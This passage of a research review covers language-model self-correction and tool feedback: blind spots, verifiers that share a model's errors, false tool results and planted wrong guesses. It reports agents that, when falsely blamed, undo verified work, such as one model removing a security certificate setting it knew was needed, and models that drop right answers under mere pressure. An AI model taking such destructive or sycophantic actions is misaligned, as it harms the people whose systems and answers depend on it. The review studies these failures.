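| Phi-4 | 71.4% | 9.2% | 87% | 32.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 49.6% | 1.6% | 97% | 27.0% |

Every model family has the blind spot, but its size varies widely within the Llama and Qwen families and doesn't fall steadily as Qwen3 models get larger. Difficulty doesn't explain the blind spot either, since Qwen3 32B corrected only 0.4% of the trivial errors in its own replies. Among closed models, Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 57% on the trivial questions and about a third on the other two sets.

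Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the GSM8K solutions, it raised the models' accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6%, not far below the 88.1% they reached when the error was in the user's message. "But" raised accuracy to about 61% and "However" to about 60%. The models could therefore correct most of these errors, but usually didn't without an added word. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the experiment doesn't measure how often adding the word would make models change a right answer to a wrong one.

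Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In ordinary collections of example answers, the median answer contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%. On the GSM8K set, it corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own replies, up from 1.9%. Its accuracy on errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which accounts for a small part of the narrower gap. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% average shouldn't be applied to current leading models, most of which have reasoning training.

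The figure is also for planted errors, most of which the models knew how to correct. Tsui showed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters their own mistakes as if the user had made them, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. So for errors that small models make themselves, moving the error out of the model's reply helps only a little. The test doesn't show whether the models could have recognised the rest.

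### Where a second look helped and where it hurt

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models on several kinds of task. The models reconsidered their answers directly on logic puzzles and word games, but wrote a critique first on BBEH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). The Gemini Pro column shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the other tasks.

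| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas (%) | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answers (%) | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice (%) | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
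| Humanity's Last Exam (%) | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Codenames (points) | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

Scores rose in 31 of 35 comparisons, including those on two more word games, Wordle and Hangman, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. The largest gains came on the logical formulas, where the model must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause holds. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about three quarters of its wrong assignments and made none of its right ones wrong. Within BBEH, too, the average gain was larger on subtasks whose answers two other models had rated easy to verify.

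A higher score after revision doesn't always mean that a model noticed its errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku first answered 11% of the questions correctly. When it revised its answers, it went from right to wrong on 8.5% of the questions and from wrong to right on 11%, so its score rose by about 2.5 percentage points. A model that discarded its first guess and made another would produce much the same pattern. In Codenames, a game in which a one-word clue has to lead a partner to the right words, the revision prompt lowered Haiku's score by a tenth. Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns.

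These results are much better than those of 2023, partly because the models are newer and partly because Stav and colleagues chose tasks that might suit self-correction. They didn't compare revision with a majority vote that used the same amount of compute, so the objection about compute still applies. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 also improved through repeated refinement, with diminishing returns.

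*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* tested a broader sample of 29 open models, with less encouraging results. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Llama 3.1 8B made the most striking gain, rising from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K. That model normally scores far above 43% on these problems, so revision may have fixed cut-off or badly formatted answers more than faulty reasoning.

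The same doubt applies to *Reinforcement Inference* (2026), in which a model answered again only where its first answer was uncertain. Accuracy on 12,032 exam questions rose from 60.7% to 84.0%, and only 107 right answers became wrong. The model got a second prompt on more than half of the questions, and its accuracy on those nearly doubled. With a gain that large, a stronger first prompt might have achieved much of it.

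### Asking for a revision without giving evidence

Asking a model to reconsider can push it to change its answer. In the FlipFlop experiment (2023), Laban and colleagues gave ten models seven classification tasks and challenged every answer with a message such as "Are you sure?". The challenge contained no information about the answer, but the models switched 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. The 2026 study of 29 models tested the effect of wording by giving 11 of the models five different revision prompts for the yes-or-no questions, with first answers held fixed. All five prompts lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, while stronger pressure to switch added more new errors than corrections.

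For an agent that can change files and services, the result can be worse than a wrong answer. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents 365 tasks in which an agent has completed work correctly and is then falsely told that the work caused a later failure. The agent's files contain records that support the work, but the facts that would settle the matter are on a system it can't reach, so it should leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

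In one task, a manager blames an approved security certificate for a mismatch on a website. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate's setting would disable secure connections, but it still removed the setting. Three other models kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

Mao and colleagues measured damage by replaying events, such as connection attempts, against the final state of the work. With Anthropic's Claude Code as the scaffold, damage occurred in 12.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5, 19.7% for Claude Opus 5, 27.3% for Grok 4.5, 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Grok 4.5's rate rose to 43.1% when the scaffold was OpenCode.

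Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and acted on it. Stronger models often cited the evidence for the existing work, then damaged it anyway, which happened in 11.5% of all Opus 5 runs. Agents that had just built and checked the work themselves did only slightly less damage on average, and they defended it with evidence less often than work they had inherited with saved records.

The damage rate for two of the models fell from 41.9% to 13.2% when a written rule required the agent to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. It fell to 10.8% when a program blocked irreversible actions if the trace showed signs of a false confession. Mao and colleagues tested only false accusations, so an agent that ignored every complaint would get a perfect score. It is unknown how many real faults these safeguards would leave in place.

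### Why a critic with the same errors adds little

A critic is useful only if it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and keeps producing answers until a verifier accepts one. If the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.3}\approx0.82$$

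If the verifier accepts 70% of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls to 0.66, and most of the benefit disappears. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the difference between this share and the original accuracy the verifier gain, and measured it for open models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from a verifier in another model family. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the ones it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted.

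Some models may also have gained little from a separate self-check because they had caught the errors they could recognise beforehand. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which gained almost nothing, already used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures shared errors most directly. Six small vision models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for each verifier's general tendency to accept answers and for how hard each error was to spot. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds, a verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its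 own.

When asked to solve the question again without seeing the proposed answer, the model made the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases. Depending on the dataset, a five-round loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the answers that were wrong at first, and 67% to 96% of them ended up both wrong and accepted.

Some errors made by strong models are hard for any verifier to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests step-by-step checking of advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in solutions by Sonnet, the weakest of the three. In experiments without controls like those of Jin and colleagues, a model can therefore look biased towards its own work when its errors are just harder to find.

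Switching to another model doesn't guarantee independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, versus the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Shared training may not explain all of this agreement, since a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key could also produce it.

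A different reviewer can still find additional errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one of these Claude reviews combined with one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The study is small, and the records of Claude's reviews don't include its raw output.

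### Training a model to check itself, and making the check easier

Models that correct themselves poorly when prompted may still learn to do it through training. In SCoRe (2024), Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train Gemini models on pairs of attempts, with extra reward when the second attempt improved on the first. On competition mathematics, a Gemini model's second attempt was 11.2 percentage points less accurate than its first before training and 4.4 points more accurate afterwards. The trained model could correct its answers without an answer key, but the training required one because the reward depended on whether the answers were right.

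Researchers disagree about which kind of training self-correction requires. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), a 2025 method called S²R showed that reinforcement learning produces usable self-correction and imitating examples does not. Yet Tsui reduced the blind spot by imitation alone. The two findings may be compatible, because Tsui's examples came from reasoning models and the test used planted errors.

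Training can also teach models to judge whether their own solutions are correct. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), this training made small models much more accurate at checking both their own work and another model's. They also used fewer tokens to solve problems.

Training matters less when checking an answer requires less knowledge than producing it. Lu and colleagues found larger verifier gains for Sudoku, logical formulas and mathematics than for factual questions. A model can check a Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits, but to check the date of a battle it has to know the date, in which case it would probably have answered correctly already.

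Some hard checks can become easier if the model asks a narrower question. For the medical images, Jin and colleagues used a discriminating test that needs no outside tool. The model produced a rival answer and identified a visible difference between the two, such as which side of the body a mark is on. A fresh session then examined the image for that difference without seeing either answer, and the original answer was kept or rejected based on what it found. An early version withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted and from 12.1% of the right ones. The full method's rate of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the best method that judged without seeing the proposed answer.

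## Experiments that vary the accuracy of tool feedback

An agent with tools can keep a wrong answer after a tool returns accurate counter-evidence, or abandon a right answer because a tool returns false information. Both errors end in a wrong answer, so researchers have to control whether the feedback is accurate to tell the two errors apart.

How far an agent should trust a tool depends on how reliable each of them is. Suppose the agent's own answer is right with probability $p$ and the tool's with probability $r$, and their errors are independent. If the two disagree and one of them is right, the probability that the agent is right is

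$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)r}$$

When a tool disagrees with an agent's answer, the answer is still more likely to be right than wrong only if the agent's confidence $p$ is higher than the tool's accuracy $r$, that is, when $p>r$. An agent that is 90% sure of its answer should give it up when a tool with 95% accuracy disagrees, because the answer's chance of being right falls to 32%. If the tool is right only 60% of the time, the chance is still 86%, and the agent should keep its answer. An agent that always deferred to its tools would do very well in experiments with accurate feedback and very badly in experiments with false feedback, so a good result in only one kind of experiment doesn't show that an agent weighs evidence well.

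### When the feedback is accurate

In the early comparison by Gou and colleagues, ChatGPT gained more from a search engine than from evidence it made up, and the contrast was sharper on some other tasks. On HotpotQA, ChatGPT's exact-match score rose from 32.7% to 40.3% with search and only to 33.1% without it. On AmbigNQ, text-davinci-003 rose from 44.2% to 50.0% with search and fell to 42.0% without it. The largest effect was in a test of toxic language. The share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation from ChatGPT in 25 tries fell from 19.2% to 4.0% when an outside scoring program rated each draft, and rose to 22.3% when the model rated its own drafts. But the same program also graded the final text, so the model was revising with scores from the program used to evaluate it.

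Gou and colleagues didn't control how often the search results were right. When an answer stayed wrong, the search may have failed or the model may have ignored a good result. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed most of this uncertainty in *Feedback Friction*. A solver model answered a question, and a program compared the answer with the correct one. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a comment on the mistake. It could see the correct answer and, for five of the nine tasks, a full worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the comment. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the comments in view. Few tools give feedback this good, though a proof checker is as reliable about whether an answer is right.

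Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared this accuracy with a target, the accuracy of a solver that made full use of its feedback. The best models ended 15% to 25% below the target on AIME 2024 and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap there is four to eight problems. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was run with and without extended reasoning. Newer models have overtaken all of them.

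Detailed comments helped much more than a bare verdict. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with GPT-4.1 mini's comments, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA it reached 96.5% with comments and 85.9% with the bare verdict. The 85.9% is surprisingly low because GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would have reached 100% by its fourth try. Jiang and colleagues also saw models return to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out on other multiple-choice tests.

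To reduce this repetition, they had the Llama 4 models produce 25 answers in each round and discarded those that had already failed. Accuracy rose but stayed below the target. They also tested four possible explanations for the shortfall:

- *Confidence*: the probability the model gave to the words of its first answer did not predict whether it would correct the answer.
- *Familiarity*: models were no more resistant to feedback about people and things whose Wikipedia pages get many visits.
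- *Complexity*: the number of reasoning steps a problem needs had little to do with the outcome.
- *Stubborn questions*: different models failed to correct different questions.

These are tests of correlation with rough measures, so they make each explanation less likely as the main cause without excluding it.

OpenAI's o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved, depending on the task, to "feedback resistance" and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. The term can mislead, though, because a solver may accept a comment that identifies a wrong step and still lack the skill to redo it. When the models had to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of base-16 arithmetic, none got above 20% after ten rounds. The experiment also can't show whether feedback makes correct answers wrong, because the program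 sent back only wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall.

Two more recent studies suggest that stronger models make better use of true feedback. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* gave four models error messages and details of failed tests on 32 programming problems that models had most often got wrong. All four improved, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, improved more steadily than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) planted errors in good answers, for example by reversing a condition in a program, and asked models to improve the answers with and without a user's complaint.

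| Model | Errors repaired without feedback | Errors repaired with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |

The condition without feedback matters because some of the repairs would have happened anyway. Gemini 3 Flash used the complaint in nearly all cases but needed it in few. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) similarly attributes only 47.7% of reasoning models' wrong-to-right changes to the feedback they had received.

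A loop can also fix an error and then discard the fix. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better. When the revisions came from Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time, so a scaffold that relied on such a judge to pick the best draft would discard many corrections.

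Agents that act in a simulated or physical space can also overlook accurate feedback. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, use the term belief inertia for cases where an agent keeps acting on its earlier belief even after the environment has returned evidence against it.

### Accurate, false and missing evidence in the same loop

False feedback does harm, but few experiments test whether an agent would be better off without the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompt, the available actions and the limit of eight steps the same, and changed only what a tool returned. In one condition, a search returned the relevant text. In another, it returned no evidence, so the agent had to rely on what it already knew. In the third, it returned paragraphs from other pages.

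The table gives accuracy for FEVER, a set of factual claims to check, and for GSM8K. For HotpotQA, it gives F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one.

| Task | Model | Accurate evidence | No evidence | False evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
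| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| GSM8K with calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, the score was lower with false evidence than with no evidence. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o lost the most, because it could answer about half of the questions from memory but almost none after the misleading searches. A better search engine raised Qwen2.5-7B's score with accurate evidence to 54.9 but left its other two scores almost unchanged.

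These scores don't show that the agents believed the false text. With false evidence, GPT-4o used 7.8 of its eight steps on average, so many runs probably kept searching until they reached the limit. If so, the agent rightly rejected the evidence but didn't fall back on its own knowledge, which it did when the search returned nothing. The FEVER scores also suggest this, because random guessing among a few labels would score far higher than 3.1%. The calculator is a clearer case of misplaced trust. It shifted whole-number results by about 10%, which is easy to overlook, and gave the same wrong result if the agent repeated the calculation.

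The agent's score depended mostly on whether it could still find accurate evidence. Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.3 without evidence, but only 9.5 when every search returned related but unhelpful pages. When only the first search returned such pages, it scored 39.1, compared with 44.8 when all the evidence was accurate. HotpotQA questions draw on several articles, so an agent usually has to search again whatever the first search returns. A later search can then supply the missing fact, and the agent may answer correctly without deciding that the first page was misleading.

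However, agents don't always recover from an early error. In a separate test that counted successful runs, false text in the first search alone caused a large share of the drop in Qwen2.5-7B's success, though GPT-4o was much more robust. Qwen2.5-7B also failed more often in runs where it hedged more at the first step, possibly because it hedged more on hard questions.

Filtering out doubtful results can also discard accurate ones. Zhang and colleagues tried a filter that ran every search twice and passed on a result only if the two versions had enough words in common. With 70% of results corrupted, the filter passed no false results to Qwen2.5-7B, but it passed on only 106 of 1,279 results, or 8%. That is close to the 9% chance that two independent results are both accurate. Without the filter, about 30% of results would have been accurate, so it discarded most of the true evidence along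 with the false. Qwen2.5-7B still gained 5.9 points, but Llama 3.1 8B, which could answer hardly anything from memory, lost 4.8.

### Errors with and without a warning

A tool can fail with a visible error, such as a timeout, or return a normal-looking result that is wrong. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of the second kind of failure, used a broken calculator that gave no error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared both kinds in longer tasks and recorded separately whether an agent noticed the failure, changed its plan and recovered.

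The study used 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel service and a trading platform. In each run with a fault, one tool call went wrong and later calls worked normally. There were four kinds of fault: a timeout, a tool that disappeared, a renamed parameter, and a result with altered content, such as a number 20% to 60% off or an item missing from a list. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning. The analysis covered 1,694 of the 1,920 trials and excluded the rest because the planned fault didn't occur in them.

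| What the tool did | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a run without faults | Same tool called three or more times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked normally | 26.8% | 63.3% | not measured |
| Timed out | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% |
| Disappeared | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% |
| Changed a parameter name | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% |
| Returned a plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% |

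Agents treated 91.3% of failures with an error message as problems, compared with 58.8% of failures where the tool returned a wrong value without one. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked. If they made such unfounded reports at the same rate when a value was wrong, they actually detected about 44% of the wrong values. Some of the others may have been impossible to detect. An agent with no other source can't tell that a share price is 20% too high, though it can spot a fuel level above the tank's capacity.

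The baseline for the final-state column is 63.3%, the share of pairs of faultless runs that ended in the same state. Faultless runs can differ because the models choose their words and actions partly at random. Against that baseline, only the loss of a tool clearly reduced recovery. The measure covers only changes to the environment, so it can miss the harm done by a wrong value. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user, for example, the account itself is still as it should be.

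After a fault, the models with extended reasoning changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often than their counterparts without it, but they noticed faults 9.3 points less often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference well within chance. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule about reasoning models, and the increase in replanning was statistically clear only for Qwen3. The noticing rates may also be too low, because a model judged whether the agent had noticed a fault from what the agent wrote next. An agent that noticed a problem and worked around it without mentioning it was counted as having missed it.

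Noticing made little difference to recovery either. Agents recovered in 55.6% of runs where they treated the result as a problem and 55.7% of the others. Within each type of fault, agents recovered somewhat more often when they noticed, but the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models. Noticing may not be enough because agents also need to know what else to try. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) found that warnings about suspicious results helped agents finish more tasks only if the warnings listed alternative tools.

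An instruction to check every result didn't raise the detection rate in the two Claude models that Kraishan tested. A short warning helped in *Tools Fail*, but the models there judged a single output on request. An agent in the middle of a longer task has to notice the anomaly while pursuing a plan.

Repeating a faulty tool call may not prevent a failure, even when the second call returns the correct data. *RITE* (2026) describes a shopping agent that received the correct data this way and then overwrote them in its later reasoning. Other errors don't cause failures right away. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), 74% of the failures from one kind of planted error, and 58% from another, appeared only after at least two more turns, when the model used the affected information.

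### Why one false result often does little lasting damage

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, gives the most encouraging figures on false feedback. The researchers took HotpotQA runs that the agent had answered correctly, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the run continue with the tools working normally. Across 3,175 altered runs with three models, 87.5% of those judged still ended with the right answer. In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent recovered without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, which is about 63% of the recoveries. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence but usually missed fluent false statements.

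Starting from successful runs makes these figures higher than they would be for all questions. The model had already shown that it could find or remember each answer, and the tools it had used to get there worked again after the single false result. The 87.5% therefore estimates how often an agent gets back to an answer within its reach, and is weak evidence about questions it would have struggled with anyway. Selecting successful runs can also exaggerate the harm done by the false result, because some of those runs might have failed on a second attempt even without it, as the variation between Kraishan's runs without faults suggests.

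The figure is also consistent with the much lower scores under persistent false evidence. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, when only the first search returned false evidence, Qwen2.5-7B kept about 87% of the score it achieved with accurate evidence. The two figures are close partly by chance, since the measures and models differ, but in both experiments later searches could supply what the false result had left out.

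A silent recovery is ambiguous. The agent may have judged the false result unreliable without saying so, known the answer from training, or found the right fact in a later search without comparing the two. Only in the first case did it respond to a discrepancy. The difference would matter if the agent had already acted on the false result, for example by sending a message, because an agent that never recognised the error would have no reason to correct the message.

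### When a true result leads to a wrong answer

Accepting true feedback doesn't guarantee a right answer. In an example from *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model had to find the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. The answer is 98,770, which is also the number of ways to choose 3 from 85, and the correct option was that both expressions were valid. Without a tool, the model gave this option a probability of 0.99. After Python confirmed that the two numbers were equal, the model switched to an option that contained only the number, because it seemed more direct, and gave that option 0.99.

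To see how common such changes were, Zhao and colleagues compared the probability that models gave to the correct answer before and after they used Python or Wikipedia. On average, tools helped when a model's initial belief in the correct answer was weak and hurt when it was strong. When Qwen3-Coder-30B's initial belief was stronger than the support that the tool-assisted runs gave the answer, 15.2% of cases went from right to wrong, compared with 0.5% of all other cases. Some difference is expected, because a model that starts out wrong cannot go from right to wrong, and a strong belief has more room to fall than to rise. Zhao and colleagues therefore shuffled the sizes of the changes among questions of similar difficulty from the same dataset. The probability of the correct answer fell from above 50% to below it in 10.2% of the shuffled cases, compared with 15.3% in the real data, so the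 shuffling could not explain about a third of the falls.

In a sample of 240 wrong answers given after tool use, human reviewers found several different faults.

| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| The tool's evidence contradicted the answer, but the model went ahead | 34.6% |
| The model treated irrelevant evidence as support | 24.6% |
| The model took partial evidence at face value | 15.4% |
| The tool was right, but the model misread what its result implied for the options | 15.0% |
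| Unclear | 10.4% |

The first row describes an agent that disregards counter-evidence, and the next two describe one that accepts tool feedback too readily. A single instruction to trust tools more, or less, would reduce some of these faults and worsen others.

The models also gave a clue more or less weight depending on how it was presented. Zhao and colleagues took misleading clues that had already turned right answers into wrong ones and put each into four prompts. The models gave up their right answer in 69.2% of cases when the clue was framed as a reflection, 49.8% when it was framed as tool output, and 44.1% when it was plain context. Adding a warning that limited the authority of the tool output reduced the rate to 19.1%. The rates are high because the clues were already known to mislead, but each clue was worded identically in all four prompts, so the differences come from the framing.

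The same kind of error occurs with images. In *ToolGate* (2026), a wrong tool output overturned a vision model's correct answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%).

### The same run with and without a recovery step

If a task succeeds after a scaffold tells a failing agent to look again or make a new plan, it might have succeeded anyway. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, therefore compared runs with and without an extra look. They used Qwen3-14B in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent reads descriptions and types commands. At one point in a task, they showed the agent an outdated observation in place of the current one. Later they made two copies of the run with the same history and household state. One copy continued as it was. In the other, the scaffold issued a "look" command and showed the agent the result. They counted a rescue if only the copy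 with the extra look succeeded, and a harm if only the other copy did.

In the main group of 106 tasks, looking again after an outdated observation changed the outcome of about a quarter of the tasks, rescuing 17 and harming 10. The net gain of 6.6 percentage points could be due to chance. After an accurate observation, the same step rescued 2 tasks and harmed 6. In a second group of 100 tasks, the net gain was 4 points after outdated observations and zero after accurate ones.

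A further test on 67 tasks compared three kinds of recovery step with simply continuing. The table shows the net number of tasks gained or lost.

| Recovery step | Immediately after an accurate observation | Four actions after an outdated one |
|---|---|---|
| Look again and see the result | −6 | +9 |
| Look again with the result hidden | −4 | +7 |
| Make a new plan from the existing context | −10 | +1 |

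Replanning alone barely helped after an outdated observation and did the most damage when nothing was wrong. This fits the pattern in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, where failed agents typically changed their next action but kept the faulty belief. But the information returned by looking again can't explain most of the gain, because eight of the ten tasks rescued by a normal look were also rescued when the result was hidden. By then the agent had taken four more actions and had probably seen newer observations, so it may already have had the information it needed. The extra command in the record might have interrupted an unproductive course, though it is unclear why a request for a new plan didn't do the same. The numbers are small, and all come from one 14-billion-parameter model.

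An outdated observation lowered the success rate more than a missing one. In a separate set of 75 tasks without a recovery step, the success rate was 81.3% with accurate observations, 72.0% when one observation was missing and 60.0% when one was two actions out of date. Similarly, false evidence had done more harm than missing evidence in the search tasks.

Since the same step can rescue or harm a run, Xiao and colleagues trained a small program to decide when to use it. Over 300 runs of these 75 tasks, the program raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and harming 2, and it never intervened when the observation was accurate. A simpler program that intervened about as often, in response to unusual observations, raised success by 2.0 points, rescuing 6 runs and harming none. The difference between the two programs could be due to chance.

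### A false observation and a wrong first guess

Most of these experiments introduce a false observation and don't establish whether the agent's first hypothesis was wrong. A false observation and a wrong hypothesis call for opposite responses. In the example of the shop with the old price, if the agent rightly suspects the database copy and a faulty monitor reports that the copy is up to date, the agent should doubt the monitor. If it wrongly suspects the cache and an accurate tool shows that the cache is empty, it should drop its hypothesis. An agent that is good at resisting false results could be bad at accepting the true ones that would correct its first guess.

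| Study | What the researchers know was wrong | What it can show about a wrong first hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | The solver's first answer | How often detailed, true feedback corrects it |
| Zhang and colleagues | The search or calculator results | Whether later evidence can make up for a false lead, if the agent formed a guess from it |
| Kraishan | One tool call or its result | Nothing direct, since the faults don't depend on what the agent believed |
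| *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | One result in a run that had succeeded | Whether an agent returns to an answer it had already been able to reach |
| Zhao and colleagues | The model's first answer, in some cases | How often tool use changes a wrong answer to a right one, and the reverse |
| Xiao and colleagues | One observation of the household | Whether a recovery step changes the outcome, but not whether it changes a belief |

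Jiang and colleagues come closest to testing how a model handles a wrong first guess, but their solver doesn't have to look for evidence, because a model that knows the solution gives it feedback on the error after every wrong answer. An agent working alone has to choose a test that could expose its mistake, which is a separate skill. Testing that skill requires giving an agent a first guess known to be wrong and accurate tools to investigate it.

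## Experiments that plant a wrong hypothesis before a search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents a wrong first guess and a search tool that could correct it. They tested ten models in 1,000 "worlds", collections of 19 to 29 documents about invented people and events, so the models couldn't answer from memory. A program wrote the documents, so Xiao and Yu knew the right answer in each world and which answer each document supported. The wrong-guess experiment used 200 of the worlds and ran each agent on the same question and documents with and without the guess.

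In one world, the question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three firsthand documents from the time name Dagny Vantiel, the right answer, and three later documents name Maren Corvane. The rest are irrelevant. In one condition, the agent received only the question. In the other, the user added: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The agent could make up to eight tool calls. The search tool returned titles and short extracts for up to three documents, and a second tool opened a document in full.

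The guess adds no evidence and the user asks the agent to check, so a careful agent should do about equally well in both conditions. Three Claude models did, but six other models lost between 15 and 44 points of accuracy. Nearly all the loss came from wrong answers rather than refusals to choose.

### Three places where the correction failed

Xiao and Yu recorded whether a search returned any counter-evidence, meaning a document that supports the right author, whether the agent opened it, and what the agent then answered. Each pair of figures in the table gives the rate without the guess, then with it. The last column counts wrong answers that name the wrong author. Claude Fable 5 is missing because it returned too many empty answers for a fair comparison.

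| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Search returned counter-evidence | Agent opened it | Wrong author named after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
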